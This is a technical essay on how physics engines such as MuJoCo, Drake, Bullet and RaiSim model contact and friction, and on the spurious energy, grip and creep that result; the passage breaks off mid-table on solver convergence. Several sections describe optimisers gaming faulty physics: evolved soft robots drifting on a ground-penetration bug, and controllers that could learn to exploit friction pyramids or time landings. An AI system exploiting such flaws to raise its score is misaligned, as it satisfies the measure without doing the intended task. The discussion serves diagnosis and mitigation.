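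$$f_n = \max(0,\; k\,p - b\,v_n),$$

where k is a stiffness and b a damping coefficient. Each contact force follows directly from the current state, so the engine doesn't need a contact solver.

Suppose a 1 kg body reaches the floor at 2 m/s just as a step begins, with a time step of h = 10 ms, a contact stiffness of k = 100,000 N/m and no damping. (Gravity adds only 0.1 m/s per step, so we can ignore it.) The body does not overlap the floor yet, so no contact force acts on it and it sinks 20 mm during the step. In the next step the spring pushes with 2,000 N for 10 ms, which changes the velocity by 20 m/s. The body leaves the floor at 18 m/s, and its kinetic energy has risen from 2 J to 162 J.

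A real spring of this stiffness would stop the body 6.3 mm down and return it at 2 m/s, all within 9.9 ms. The whole bounce fits inside one step, so the engine samples the force once, at far too great a depth, and applies it for far too long. For a body that sinks for a full step before the spring acts, the exit speed is

$$v_{\text{out}} = \left(\frac{h^2 k}{m} - 1\right) v_{\text{in}},$$

provided that h²k/m is more than 2. Doubling the timestep to 20 ms raises the exit speed to 78 m/s.

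Most bodies make contact partway through a step, so the first overlap can be anything up to 20 mm. In this example, the body gains energy unless the first overlap is between 2 and 4 mm, which is a tenth of the possible range.

A damper makes things worse here. With b set to 632 N·s/m, the value that would just prevent oscillation in continuous time, the damper adds 1,265 N to the first push because the body is still moving downwards when the engine evaluates the force. The body then leaves the surface at about 31 m/s.

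The example has hω = 3.2, well above the limit of 2 for a spring under semi-implicit Euler. Staying below 2 isn't quite enough, though. An attached spring's energy wobbles within each cycle and comes back, but a foot can leave the floor partway through the wobble and keep the surplus. The conserved quantity from the previous section gives a bound on the gain from one bounce:

$$\frac{E_{\text{out}}}{E_{\text{in}}} \le \frac{1}{1 - h^2\omega^2/4}.$$

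That is about 2% at hω = 0.3 and a factor of 2.3 at hω = 1.5. A landing can gain or lose depending on when it falls within the step, and a controller that runs on the same clock could learn to time its landings.

Shortening the step in the example to 1 ms brings the exit speed within 1.5% of the correct 2 m/s but takes ten times the computation. The alternative is a softer spring, which lets bodies sink further. To keep a 50 g toe stable at h = 2 ms, the stiffness must stay below 50,000 N/m, and a 50 kg robot standing on that toe sinks 10 mm into the floor.

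### Correcting the overlap through the velocity

Engines based on the contact laws don't need a spring. They look for a force that leaves the contact point with an acceptable velocity at the end of the step. If the bodies only touch, any vₙ⁺ ≥ 0 will do. If they already overlap, the engine asks for some separating speed as well. The best-known form of this position correction is Baumgarte's:

$$v_n^{+} \ge \frac{\beta\, p}{h}.$$

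The correction factor β is the fraction of the overlap to remove in one step. The earlier form of the Signorini condition, d + h vₙ⁺ ≥ 0, is equivalent to β = 1 for overlapping bodies.

With 5 mm of overlap, β = 0.2 and h = 1/240 s, the required speed is 0.2 × 0.005 × 240 = 0.24 m/s. With β = 1 it would be 1.2 m/s. One step later, 4 mm of overlap remains and the required speed drops to 0.19 m/s. But the body is already moving at 0.24 m/s, and contact forces can't pull it back, so it keeps the correction velocity unless the engine discards it.

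On a level floor, gravity reduces the 0.24 m/s separation speed by 0.041 m/s per step. For this overlap, the correction fades at about the same rate, so a box rises gently to the surface without hopping. Gravity doesn't slow a body pushed away from a wall or two limbs pushed apart, so they separate at the full 0.24 m/s. With deeper overlaps, gravity doesn't slow the body enough even on a floor, and a box that starts 20 mm deep gets 0.96 m/s and rises nearly 3 cm above the surface.

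Unusually, a shorter timestep can increase this error. For a given overlap and a fixed β, halving the timestep h doubles the exit speed. Overlaps from ordinary impacts shrink with h, which cancels the effect, but overlaps from squeezing or from placing one body inside another may not shrink.

Some engines correct the overlap in a separate step. According to *Mechanical Models II*, the biomechanics simulator ArtiSynth has a stabilisation step that solves a separate problem to find the position corrections. If an engine moves bodies apart this way without changing their velocities, it removes the exit speed but not all of the free energy. Lifting a 50 kg robot by 5 mm still gives it 2.5 J of potential energy.

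### MuJoCo's softened contact problem

MuJoCo's developers reject plain spring-dampers because a penalty force depends only on position and velocity, not on the forces pressing the bodies together. They argue that this introduces an error at every step, leaving the simulator "perpetually in error-correction mode", in the words of MuJoCo's documentation. MuJoCo instead uses a virtual spring-damper to set a target acceleration for the contact solver.

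That target is the reference acceleration,

$$a_{\text{ref}} = \kappa\,p - \gamma\,v_n ,$$

where κ and γ play the parts of stiffness and damping but describe accelerations instead of forces. The solver then finds the contact forces that minimise

$$\tfrac12 f^{\top}(G + R)\,f + f^{\top}(a_{\text{free}} - a_{\text{ref}})$$

among all the forces inside the friction cones. G is the Delassus matrix, a_free is the acceleration that the contact points would have without contact forces, and R, the regulariser, is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. If R were zero, the contact would follow the reference acceleration exactly, as far as the friction cones allow. A larger R lets the contact give way.

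R also determines how a box divides its load among four corners, which the rigid contact laws do not specify. With R added to the diagonal of G, only one division minimizes the objective.

Users don't set R directly. They choose an impedance between 0 and 1 for each contact, written s here because d already stands for distance, and MuJoCo computes

$$R = \frac{1-s}{s}\,\hat G ,$$

where Ĝ is an estimate of the diagonal of G. For a single contact with an exact estimate, the resulting acceleration is a weighted average:

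$$a = s\,a_{\text{ref}} + (1-s)\,a_{\text{free}} .$$

An impedance of 0.9 means that the contact force moves the acceleration 90% of the way from its unconstrained value to the reference acceleration. For a box that just touches the floor, with no overlap and no speed, the reference acceleration is zero. The floor therefore carries 90% of the box's weight before the box sinks at all, and the virtual spring has to supply only the remaining 10%. A penalty spring would carry none of the weight until the box had sunk.

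### How far things sink

A box comes to rest when its acceleration is zero. Setting a = 0, vₙ = 0 and a_free = −g in the weighted average gives

$$s\,\kappa\,p = (1-s)\,g .$$

MuJoCo derives κ from a time constant T, which describes how quickly the contact tries to remove an overlap, and a damping ratio ζ:

$$\kappa = \frac{s}{s_w^2\,T^2\,\zeta^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{(1-s)\,s_w^2\,T^2\,\zeta^2}{s^2}\;g .$$

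Here, s_w is the impedance at the far edge of a thin soft layer. MuJoCo's modelling guide gives defaults of T = 0.02 s and ζ = 1, with the impedance rising smoothly from 0.9 at the surface to 0.95 at a depth of 1 mm. Because s depends on p, solving the equation takes a few iterations, which give s ≈ 0.913 and p ≈ 0.37 mm. With a constant impedance of 0.95, the depth would be 0.20 mm. MuJoCo caps the impedance at 0.9999, at which the box sinks less than half a micrometre.

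The depth does not depend on the box's mass, so a matchbox and an anvil, each resting on one contact point, both sink 0.37 mm. For a free object, Ĝ is 1/m, so R is proportional to 1/m and the contact force is proportional to m, as is the weight.

This parameterisation makes contacts much easier to simulate. A penalty spring would need a natural frequency of about 160 rad/s to limit a box's sinking to 0.37 mm. MuJoCo's contact does so at about 50 rad/s, so the timestep can be roughly three times as long.

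The mass cancels only because gravity accelerates everything equally. MuJoCo's documentation words the result more broadly, as independence from effective mass under a constant external load, but its own formula depends on the unconstrained acceleration, which for a fixed force is larger in a lighter object. In general, a contact at rest that carries a force f sinks by

$$p = \frac{1-s}{s\,\kappa}\,\hat G f .$$

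Beyond 1 mm, the penetration depth under MuJoCo's default settings is 0.00002 s² times the force divided by the effective mass. If a gripper presses a 100 g block against a table with 50 N, the block sinks about 10 mm into the table. If a 50 kg robot stands on one foot and MuJoCo estimates the foot's effective mass at 5 kg, the foot sinks about 2 mm, over five times as far as a free box.

The estimate Ĝ is another weak point. By default, MuJoCo computes it once from the robot's initial posture, averages it over directions and ignores how the links affect each other. The floor's softness at a given foot therefore depends partly on the posture in which the designer defined the robot. The documentation describes the errors as usually modest but warns about long chains of links far from their starting posture. In severe cases, R falls close to zero, the contact becomes almost infinitely hard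 and the simulation diverges. An optional setting computes the exact diagonal in the current posture at every step.

### Bounce that nobody asked for

Restitution is the share of its approach speed that a body keeps when it rebounds. Engines that constrain velocities usually set it directly, by requiring

$$v_n^{+} \ge -e\,v_n^{-} ,$$

where vₙ⁻ is the (negative) velocity before impact and e runs from 0 for a dead stop to 1 for a perfect bounce. The body keeps a share e² of its energy.

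Position correction interferes with the restitution setting e. A body that arrives at speed v can be up to hv deep when the engine detects contact, where h is the time step, and Baumgarte's term then sets a target separation speed of up to βv. So with e = 0 and β = 0.2, a body can leave the surface at a fifth of its approach speed. The formulation of Le Lidec and colleagues adds the restitution and Baumgarte terms together. With e = 0.9 and β = 0.2, a ball caught at full depth leaves at 1.1 times its approach speed, with 21% more kinetic energy than it arrived with.

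MuJoCo has no restitution coefficient. To make contacts bounce, users lower the damping ratio ζ, or they enter stiffness and damping directly and set the damping to zero for a perfectly elastic collision. With ζ = 0.2 and short time steps, a body rebounds at a little over half its approach speed. Newton, another simulator, can use MuJoCo's solver for contacts, but Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* explains that a stiffness or damping of zero triggers MuJoCo's defaults. A user who enters zero damping there to get an elastic collision would get almost no bounce.

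Spurious rebound appears in MuJoCo when the virtual spring is too fast for the timestep. For a constant impedance and a damping ratio of 1, the rebound with the engine's ordinary integrators works out as follows:

| Time constant T | Rebound speed ÷ approach speed |
|---|---|
| 2h | 0 to 0.25 |
| h | 1 to 2 |
| h/2 | 3 to 7 |

The ranges arise because the body can land at different points within a timestep. If a designer sets T to 1 ms to make the floor harder but keeps the default timestep of 2 ms, a body that lands at 2 m/s would leave at 6 to 14 m/s.

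A safety flag, refsafe, is on by default and prevents the worst of this. According to MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, the solver replaces T with 2h whenever T is smaller than 2h. In the example it would use 4 ms, so the body would leave at no more than 0.5 m/s, but the floor would be softer than the designer specified.

That check covers only T, although the natural frequency of the virtual spring is 1/(Tζ). If a user keeps the default T of 20 ms and sets ζ = 0.05 for a very bouncy contact, the time constant passes the check easily, but the spring has a frequency of 1,000 rad/s. At h = 2 ms, a body can then leave at 3.2 times its approach speed, with ten times the energy.

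MuJoCo's new discrete integrator closes this gap. It keeps contact springs stable at any timestep h, but a contact with Tζ below h would still rebound. A very stiff implicit spring removes the whole overlap in one step, like Baumgarte's correction with β = 1, and can return the body at up to its approach speed. Under this integrator, refsafe therefore checks Tζ and, if it is too small, substitutes the stiffest spring that doesn't rebound. The integrator also adds damping that grows with h/T, which makes intentionally bouncy contacts less bouncy.

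### Evolved robots that the floor pushed along

In the best-known case of a simulated body gaining spurious energy from the floor, the search could change the timestep. A controller normally can't do that, but evolution can when it also designs the body and the engine chooses the timestep based on that body.

In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Nick Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues at Cornell and the University of Wyoming built these soft robots from small cubes, some passive and some that swelled and shrank by 20% like muscles. Each robot's score was how far its centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles in a simulator called VoxCAD. Each experiment had 35 runs of 1,000 generations, with 30 robots per generation, or about a million evaluations in total.

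Lehman and colleagues, who include Cheney and several of his co-authors, describe what went wrong. To save computation, the simulator set the time step according to each robot's estimated stability, with shorter steps for robots that had more cells. Some robots evolved to have only a few cells, so the simulator used a long step for them. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps before the simulator detected a collision, and the force that corrected the overlap threw them upwards. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

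The mechanism is the same as in the 1 kg example, but the body is soft instead of rigid. The exit speed there grows with the square of h, so even a slightly longer step gives a useful increase in speed. Lehman and colleagues give no stiffnesses, step sizes or energies, so the size of the gain is unknown. Their account is still unusually good evidence because it comes from the people who ran the experiments and identifies the cause and the fix. The researchers raised the minimum body size, changed the timestep calculation to reduce ground penetration and increased the damping at the ground.

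People who repeat the story often cite the 2013 paper for it, as does the catalogue *Specification Gaming Examples*, which credits Lehman and colleagues as its source for the case. The gait that the 2013 paper calls "Jitter" is probably different from the floor exploit, because the robots that used it had long bodies and moved by bouncing a large rear section, whereas the exploit depended on having very few cells.

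### A block that shot out of a gripper

Overlap is harder to resolve in a gripper because the gripper pushes on an object from two sides. A floor can push an overlapping body upwards until it is clear, but a block squeezed between a finger and a hard surface stays overlapped until it slips out sideways. Algoryx's *Stable Simulations*, part of the manual for the AGX engine, warns that large penetrations create large forces that push the geometry back out, and that small objects need a higher simulation frequency.

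In *Debugging a new RL manipulation environment*, Frizza (2026) trained a simulated arm in MuJoCo to pick up a cube. Some training runs crashed when infinite or undefined numbers appeared in the simulation state. A debugging tool saved the last 100 steps before each crash. The first recordings showed the robot intersecting itself, so Frizza ended any episode in which that happened. The crashes became rarer but did not stop, and later recordings showed the gripper squeezing the cube against the robot's base until the cube shot out at high speed.

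Frizza had made the contacts very stiff in earlier experiments because the fingers sank too far into objects. By the formula for resting depth, light blocks under strong grippers sink by millimetres at the default settings. Stiffening the contact reduces the sinking but raises the energy stored by a given overlap. A finger closing at 1 m/s moves 2 mm in a 2 ms step, so it can be 2 mm inside a block before the engine detects any contact. With a contact stiffness of 10,000 N/m, that overlap stores 0.02 J, enough to throw a 100 g block at 0.6 m/s. With 1,000,000 N/m, it stores 2 J, and the block could leave at over 6 m/s. The motor doesn't need to be strong enough to compress the contact this far, because the time step places the finger inside the block.

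After Frizza restored the default softness, the blowups became very infrequent. This suggests that stiffness caused them, but Frizza also replaced the gripper's detailed mesh with a plain box and changed the friction settings, which may have contributed. The ejected block earned no reward, so the simulator fault occurred during training but was not exploited, though in a throwing task the same fault would have raised the score.

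### Whether softness is realism

MuJoCo's developers argue that soft contact is better physics because all materials deform and designers usually choose soft materials for the parts of a robot that touch things. When a compressed pad springs back, it pushes on the object while the two move apart, which strict contact laws forbid. An object resting in a soft surface should also rise slightly as it starts to slide, as it does in MuJoCo. The developers regard the soft model as a different approximation to reality from the rigid one, not merely an approximation to the rigid one.

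Soft contact also lets a program calculate force from motion, which several methods for planning and for fitting models to data require. If a robot pushes against a rigid wall without moving, its motion contains no information about how hard it pushes.

Le Lidec and colleagues instead prefer the strict laws. They accept compliance as physics when its value is a property of the material, but point out that it affects the solver in the same way as a purely numerical regulariser. Both add a positive diagonal to G, which makes the problem easier to solve whether or not the values are physical, so a simulation can run smoothly even when its softness is wrong.

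The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks, and much of it is about where the parameter values come from. MuJoCo's defaults are hard to defend as realistic. A 1 kg box that sinks 0.37 mm implies a floor stiffness of about 27,000 N/m, while a 50 kg box that sinks equally far into the same floor implies 1.3 million N/m. Rubber doesn't stiffen in proportion to the mass of whatever stands on it. The developers recommend entering stiffness and damping directly when fitting a model to measurements, but MuJoCo scales those values by the effective mass too. Someone who matches a real foot pad this way has to redo the fit if the mass changes.

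MuJoCo also models each contact as if the objects had regained their shape since the last one. The developers give the example of a finger that presses into a soft material, withdraws faster than the material recovers, and presses again. The second push should feel different because the dent is still there, but the simulation leaves the dent out. A simulated robot that taps quickly on foam would get full support from each tap, which real foam would not give.

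Rigid contact isn't necessarily safer, because rigid engines need position correction, which can also add energy that shouldn't be there. But a soft contact is realistic only if someone has fitted it to the materials being simulated. Research on robot hands shows little sign of such checks, even though squeezing is central to the task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 learning methods and describes penetration depth as a property "of the compliance someone chose, not of the engine". One project rejected planned two-handed grasps with more than 1.5 mm of total penetration. But Abuelsamen found that the papers that report a depth don't measure it in the physics that produced the motion. They may check a grasp or a recorded human movement before the simulation runs, but they don't report how far the fingers sink into the object while the trained controller holds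 it.

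## Friction approximations and traction that real surfaces would not give

Friction under its feet limits how hard a walking robot can push itself forwards. For a 50 kg robot on a floor with μ = 0.8, Coulomb's law sets that limit at 392 N in every horizontal direction. Most engines simplify the law to make it easier to solve, which can give a foot more or less grip than a real floor would.

### Two pyramids in place of a cone

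Take two perpendicular axes along the surface, and write f_x and f_y for the parts of the friction force along them. Coulomb's law then reads

$$\sqrt{f_x^2 + f_y^2} \le \mu f_n .$$

For a given normal force, the allowed friction forces fill a circle of radius μfₙ. Some solvers can only handle straight-line limits, so their designers replace the circle with a polygon, which turns the cone into a pyramid. The simplest choice limits each axis separately:

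$$|f_x| \le \mu f_n, \qquad |f_y| \le \mu f_n .$$

Le Lidec and colleagues give this form, a square drawn around the circle, as the typical four-sided pyramid. At a corner, both components reach their limits and the total force is √2 μfₙ, 41% more than the circle allows.

MuJoCo offers a pyramid that stays inside the cone. It builds each contact force from four non-negative amounts λ₁ to λ₄, one for each edge of the pyramid:

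$$f_n = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \lambda_3 + \lambda_4, \qquad f_x = \mu(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2), \qquad f_y = \mu(\lambda_3 - \lambda_4).$$

These forces are exactly the ones that satisfy |f_x| + |f_y| ≤ μfₙ. The square now has its corners on the axes, and on the diagonal the limit falls to μfₙ/√2, which is 29% too little. For the 50 kg robot the differences are large:

| Direction of the friction force | Round cone | Separate limits | Pyramid inside the cone |
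|---|---|---|---|
| Along an axis | 392 N | 392 N | 392 N |
| 22.5° from an axis | 392 N | 425 N | 300 N |
| 45° from an axis | 392 N | 555 N | 277 N |

Suppose a block should start to slip on a 39° slope. If the slope ran along the diagonal between the two friction axes, the block would hold until 48° under separate limits for each axis, but would slip at 29° with MuJoCo's pyramid. A pyramid with more sides reduces the error but takes more computation. An eight-sided pyramid inside the friction cone underestimates the friction limit by at most 7.6%.

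If the pyramid's axes stay fixed to the floor, a robot can gain grip by choosing its heading. With a separate friction limit on each axis, a robot moving at 3 m/s along the diagonal could stop in 41 cm instead of 57 cm. The robot can also gain grip without turning. A real foot that uses all its grip to push forwards has none left to resist a sideways slip, but a simulated foot with separate limits still has the full 392 N sideways. A controller could therefore push as hard as the floor allows and brace its legs outwards at the same time. One can check for this by rotating the robot and its task by 45° on a level floor, which would not change the reward if the friction were correct.

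MuJoCo's pyramid has the opposite fault, which gets worse if the user adds torsional friction, the resistance to twisting on the spot. The pyramid then limits the sum of twisting resistance and forward grip, each measured as a fraction of its maximum. A foot that uses half its twisting resistance has only half its forward grip left, whereas the round version of the limit would leave 87%.

### Why sliding bodies veer

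A pyramid also changes the direction of friction on a sliding body. The maximum dissipation principle selects the friction force that removes energy fastest. With a circular limit, that force points straight against the motion, but with a polygon it is almost always at a corner, so it usually points at an angle to the motion.

Suppose a foot carrying the robot's whole weight slides at 10° to the x axis. If the x and y components of friction have separate limits, both reach their limit of 392 N. The combined force points 35° away from the direction opposite the slide, and about 318 N of it acts sideways to the motion. The two velocity components shrink at equal rates, so the smaller one reaches zero first and the foot then slides along the x axis. The corners of MuJoCo's friction pyramid lie on the axes, so friction at first slows only the x component of velocity. Once the two velocity components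 are equal, the foot slides along the diagonal.

Le Lidec and colleagues saw this deflection in a cube sliding along a plane. Under the pyramid model, the cube picked up a sideways velocity and left its straight path. A controller could use this force to steer a robot, but only while the robot's feet are slipping.

### Sliding feet that lift off the floor

The convex models keep the round cone but change what happens perpendicular to the surface. For a sliding contact, they require the forces and velocities to satisfy

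$$f_n\left(\frac{d}{h} + v_n^{+}\right) + f_t^{\top} v_t^{+} = 0 .$$

Friction on a sliding contact is at its limit and opposes the motion, so the second term equals −μfₙ‖v_t⁺‖. Dividing by fₙ and multiplying by h gives

$$d + h\,v_n^{+} = h\,\mu\,\lVert v_t^{+} \rVert .$$

The left side is the gap at the end of the step, which would be zero under the Signorini condition. Beker and colleagues trace the difference to one term, the de Saxcé correction, which exact models include and convex models drop because it makes the problem nonconvex.

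A foot sliding at 2 m/s with a friction coefficient of 0.8 and a timestep of 5 ms glides 8 mm above the floor, which still exerts support and friction forces on it. It could pass over a 5 mm ledge that would catch a real foot. The foot's height above the floor is proportional to the timestep, the friction coefficient and the sliding speed, so contacts that stick are unaffected.

The start of a slide can be more dramatic. Put a small block exactly on the floor with a forward speed of 2 m/s. Gravity would give it a downward speed of 0.049 m/s over the step. If the floor changes its vertical speed by J, friction takes 0.8J from its forward speed, and the condition above becomes

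$$J - 0.049 = 0.8\,(2 - 0.8\,J),$$

which gives J ≈ 1.01 m/s. The block leaves the step moving forwards at 1.20 m/s and upwards at 0.96 m/s, and rises nearly 5 cm. Under the exact laws it would still be on the floor, moving at 1.96 m/s. A shorter timestep reduces the gliding height but hardly changes this first kick.

The normal force does positive work on the block while pushing it upwards, but friction removes more energy. Per kilogram, the sliding motion loses about 1.3 J and the upward motion gains about 0.5 J. Because the block loses energy overall, an energy balance, which reveals only unexplained gains, would not reveal the error. A running robot could scuff a toe on the floor and turn forward speed into height without using its motors. Average grip falls less than one might expect, because over a long series of hops the average normal force must still equal the robot's weight, and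 friction stays proportional to the normal force.

MuJoCo's developers acknowledge that in their model an object can begin to slip only if it also moves perpendicular to the surface. They call the effect small and defend it as realistic for soft surfaces, but that defence applies only if the object rises no further than it had sunk. In MuJoCo the virtual spring-damper replaces the d/h term, and with a damping ratio of 1 the lift is about 2Tμv, where T is the contact's time constant. At the default T of 20 ms, a box that sinks 0.37 mm at rest should be out of the surface once it slides at a few centimetres per second. MuJoCo's contacts exert no force beyond a set margin, normally zero, so the box would then skip along the floor instead of gliding above it. Shortening the timestep without changing T would not prevent this.

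RaiSim keeps sliding feet on the floor but gives up maximum dissipation. Le Lidec and colleagues show that its sliding velocity satisfies

$$v_t^{+} \propto -f_t - \frac{\mu^2 f_n}{G_{nn}}\,G_{tn} ,$$

where G_nn and G_tn describe how a push perpendicular to the surface changes the contact point's velocity perpendicular to and along the surface. For a point mass G_tn is zero, so friction opposes the motion as it should. For a bent leg, pushing up on the foot usually moves it sideways too, and friction then points in a slightly wrong direction and removes less energy.

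### What the sliding cubes did

Le Lidec and colleagues reimplemented the main contact models in one program with the same collision detection and body dynamics, so differences in motion come from the contact model or its solver. When they simulated a cube sliding on a plane, the convex model made it bounce, and its energy differed significantly from the analytical answer. RaiSim's model came closer but dissipated too little energy. The solver for the exact laws closely matched the analytical answer.

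In a second test, a force that rose from 0 to 20 N over one second dragged a 1 kg cube with μ = 0.4. The cube should reach about 6.5 m/s by the end, which is very fast for an object that a robot handles but was chosen to make the errors visible. The gliding formula gives a height of 2.6 mm at that speed with a 1 ms timestep. The convex model's path error grew in proportion to the timestep, as the formula implies. The timestep had little effect on the cube's energy under the exact laws or RaiSim's model, but RaiSim's cube slid too fast.

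### Feet that creep

Another error makes feet slide when they should stay still. A block on a 20° slope with μ = 0.8 should not move, since it would need nearly twice that angle to slip. In a regularised model like MuJoCo's, it slides slowly downhill.

The cause is the regulariser R, which makes contacts soft, combined with the way MuJoCo handles friction. Perpendicular to the surface, the virtual spring pushes back in proportion to the overlap. Along the surface there is no spring, because MuJoCo does not store the place where the foot first landed. The reference acceleration is pure damping, −γv_t, so for a contact within its friction limit the solver enforces

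$$a_t + R_t f_t = -\gamma\,v_t ,$$

where R_t is the part of R that applies along the surface. If the block is at rest and not accelerating, a_t and v_t are zero, so f_t must be zero as well. A motionless contact cannot carry any sideways load. The block speeds up until the damping term balances the load, and then creeps at a steady speed of

$$v_{\text{creep}} = \frac{R_t\,\lVert f_t\rVert}{\gamma} .$$

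With MuJoCo's default contact settings and round friction cone, a block on one contact point creeps down a 20° slope at about 3 mm/s. Neither a higher friction coefficient nor a shorter timestep stops the creep.

Beker and colleagues give the example of a pen held upright between two fingers, which slips down however hard the fingers press. In MuJoCo, pressing harder helps a little, because the impedance rises from 0.9 to 0.95 with penetration depth, which cuts R by about half. If the fingers are much heavier than the pen, the creep slows from about 5 mm/s to 2.5 mm/s, so a 15 cm pen still slips its own length in a minute.

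The softness of real materials does not explain this creep. A rubber foot under a sideways load shears some distance, stops, and springs back when the load is removed, whereas a creeping contact keeps moving for as long as the load lasts. Le Lidec and colleagues pushed sideways on a simulated Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, as it stood still. When they added compliance along the surface, dry friction vanished and the contacts oscillated instead of holding still.

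MuJoCo has two settings that reduce creep. Both work best with the elliptic cone, its name for the round cone in its more general form, which also allows different friction coefficients along the two axes (for a skate, say). The first, impratio, divides the regulariser along the surface without changing the friction coefficient:

$$R_t = \frac{R_n}{\text{impratio}} .$$

Here R_n is the regulariser perpendicular to the surface. Raising impratio from its default of 1 to 10 cuts the creep on the slope to 0.3 mm/s, but very high values make the problem harder to solve accurately. The setting works poorly with the pyramid because every edge mixes normal and sideways force, so there is no separate sideways part to stiffen.

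The second setting, noslip, runs after the main solver. It solves for the friction forces again with R set to zero and leaves the normal forces unchanged. This suppresses creep, but friction at one contact also changes the motion perpendicular to the surface at others, and noslip doesn't correct the normal forces to match. MuJoCo's documentation calls noslip an ad hoc correction that can occasionally cause instabilities in models with complex contacts. A hand holding an object in several fingers is such a model, and also the one in which creep does the most harm. With the new discrete integrator, noslip makes a further approximation by leaving out the extra inertia that represents tendons and servos.

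### A quadruped on flat and rough ground

Le Lidec and colleagues also tested how much the contact model affects how well a walking robot, Solo-12, keeps to a target speed. They ran the robot under model predictive control, which repeatedly plans the next short stretch of motion from the robot's current state.

On flat ground with μ = 0.9, the contact model hardly affected the robot's speed, because its feet mostly stuck and the models differ mainly in how they treat sliding. On bumpy ground with 10 cm roughness and μ = 0.3, the feet slipped often, and the speeds under the convex model and RaiSim's model differed significantly from the speed under the exact laws.

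The exact laws are an imperfect standard in this test, because their solver sometimes ran out of iterations on the rough ground and there was no real robot to compare with. The result still suggests that a policy has little opportunity to exploit sliding errors when it trains on grippy, level floors, and much more when it trains on ice, gravel or steep slopes. Designers often add such terrain to make a policy robust.

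### Friction fitted to real tosses

The friction coefficient that best reproduces real motion in a simulator may not be the measured one, even when the simulator's friction law is reasonable. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, used recordings of 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. A tilt test measured the real friction coefficient as 0.18. They searched for the friction, stiffness and damping values with which each simulator best reproduced the tosses. The best friction coefficient was 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet.

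The errors were sensitive to this coefficient because the cube slid a lot. Using the measured 0.18 would therefore have made all three simulations worse, with too much friction in Drake and too little in Bullet. Bullet's fitted value was above 0.18 even though its friction pyramid should favour a lower one, since Bullet limits the friction components separately and so overstates grip on the diagonal. The fitted coefficient probably compensates for other errors, such as those in impacts. Drake and Bullet produced too little bounce, and some simulated cubes slid where the real one had bounced and landed on a different face.

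Simulated feet can also lack grip that real ones have. Acosta and colleagues compared Drake and MuJoCo with recordings of Cassie, a two-legged robot, landing from jumps. When Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, it twisted more in both simulators than in reality. The researchers suggest that the real feet touched the ground over a patch, which can resist twisting, while the simulated feet touched it only at points, which can't.

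### Whether controllers gain from false traction

None of these experiments involved a trained controller. Solo-12's planner corrected for errors as they appeared and could not learn a gait that relied on them, so its results show how much friction errors change motion but not whether a trained policy would learn to exploit them.

Reports of strange gaits also rarely establish whether faulty friction caused them. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. This looks like a case of faulty friction, but they do not say which part of the engine was at fault. The evolved soft robots that vibrated across the floor drew their energy from ground penetration. A vibrating gait can also be physically possible, since toy robots made from a toothbrush head and a small motor cross real tables that way.

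A policy that learns to run is more likely to exploit the 41% of extra grip under separate limits than creep, because the extra grip is large enough to help a robot accelerate, brake or climb. Creep can produce net movement when a foot pushes one way while lightly loaded and the other way while heavily loaded. The foot creeps further in the first direction, whereas real friction would hold it still both times. For a foot with an effective mass of 5 kg that pushes with 50 N each way, the net drift at MuJoCo's default settings is under 2 mm/s. That is useless for running, but it could matter in a task that rewards a hand for shifting an object slightly in its grip.

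To test whether the friction pyramid is responsible, an experimenter could replay the same controller with a round cone, keeping the coefficient and everything else the same. A gait that depends on the pyramid's corners would then slip. Comparing how far each foot slips before and after the change would distinguish such a gait from one that merely moves oddly.

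## Contact solvers that stop before they converge

An engine can get contact forces wrong even with good equations if its solver stops too early. This error is separate from soft contacts and friction pyramids, which are errors in the equations themselves. Contact solvers approach the answer in repeated passes, and most engines stop after a limited number of them. GPU simulators often fix that number in advance. The remaining error is usually small, but it becomes large when a heavy object rests on a light one.

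### One contact at a time

According to MuJoCo's documentation, the most common solver in physics simulators is projected Gauss-Seidel (PGS). It starts with a guess for every contact force, often zero, and takes the contacts in turn. For contact i, it works out the normal velocity vᵢ that the current forces would produce. It then changes that contact's normal force by just enough to bring vᵢ to zero, holding all other forces fixed:

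$$f_i \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; f_i - \frac{v_i}{h\,G_{ii}}\right).$$

Here Gᵢᵢ describes how much a push at contact i changes the velocity at that contact, and the maximum prevents the contact from pulling. The solver corrects the friction force in a similar way, reduces it to μfₙ if it exceeds that limit, and moves to the next contact. One pass through all the contacts is called a sweep. Each correction changes the velocities at contacts the solver has already corrected, so it has to sweep again.

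Suppose that two contacts have the matrix

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Up to a scale factor, this describes a frictionless box 1 m tall and 13 cm wide, seen from the side and standing on its two bottom edges. A push at one edge lifts the other edge 90% as much. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two forces, one sweep does this:

$$e_1 \leftarrow -0.9\,e_2, \qquad e_2 \leftarrow -0.9\,e_1 = 0.81\,e_2^{\text{old}} .$$

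The error shrinks by a factor of 0.81 per sweep, so 43% of it remains after four sweeps and 12% after ten. Getting it below 1% takes 22 sweeps.

Each edge of the box should carry half the weight. After four sweeps from zero, the first edge carries 74% and the second 28%. The total is only 2% too high, so the box doesn't sink, but it begins to tip towards the second edge with an angular acceleration of 3.5 rad/s². Each force on its own obeys the contact laws. Beker and colleagues note that PGS keeps its forces inside the friction cones throughout, so stopping it early gives forces that are admissible but inaccurate.

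MuJoCo's developers report that, for typical robot models, ten sweeps give results practically indistinguishable from the exact minimum. This is partly because MuJoCo uses soft contact, where a regulariser R adds to the diagonal of G and weakens the coupling between contacts. At an impedance of 0.9, each sweep multiplies the error in the two-edge example by 0.66 instead of 0.81, so only 1.5% of it remains after ten sweeps.

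### A heavy box on a light one

Large mass ratios are much harder for PGS. Put a box of mass M on a box of mass m, which rests on the floor, and consider only vertical forces. The same algebra shows that each sweep multiplies the error by

$$\frac{M}{M+m}.$$

In the first sweep, the floor stops the light box from falling. The solver then pushes the two boxes apart, but the light box moves so easily that a small push satisfies this contact. That push drives the light box into the floor, which the next sweep must correct. At large mass ratios, each early sweep therefore adds support equal to about the weight of the light box.

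| Upper mass ÷ lower mass | Share of the upper box's weight supported after 10 sweeps | Sweeps needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 7 |
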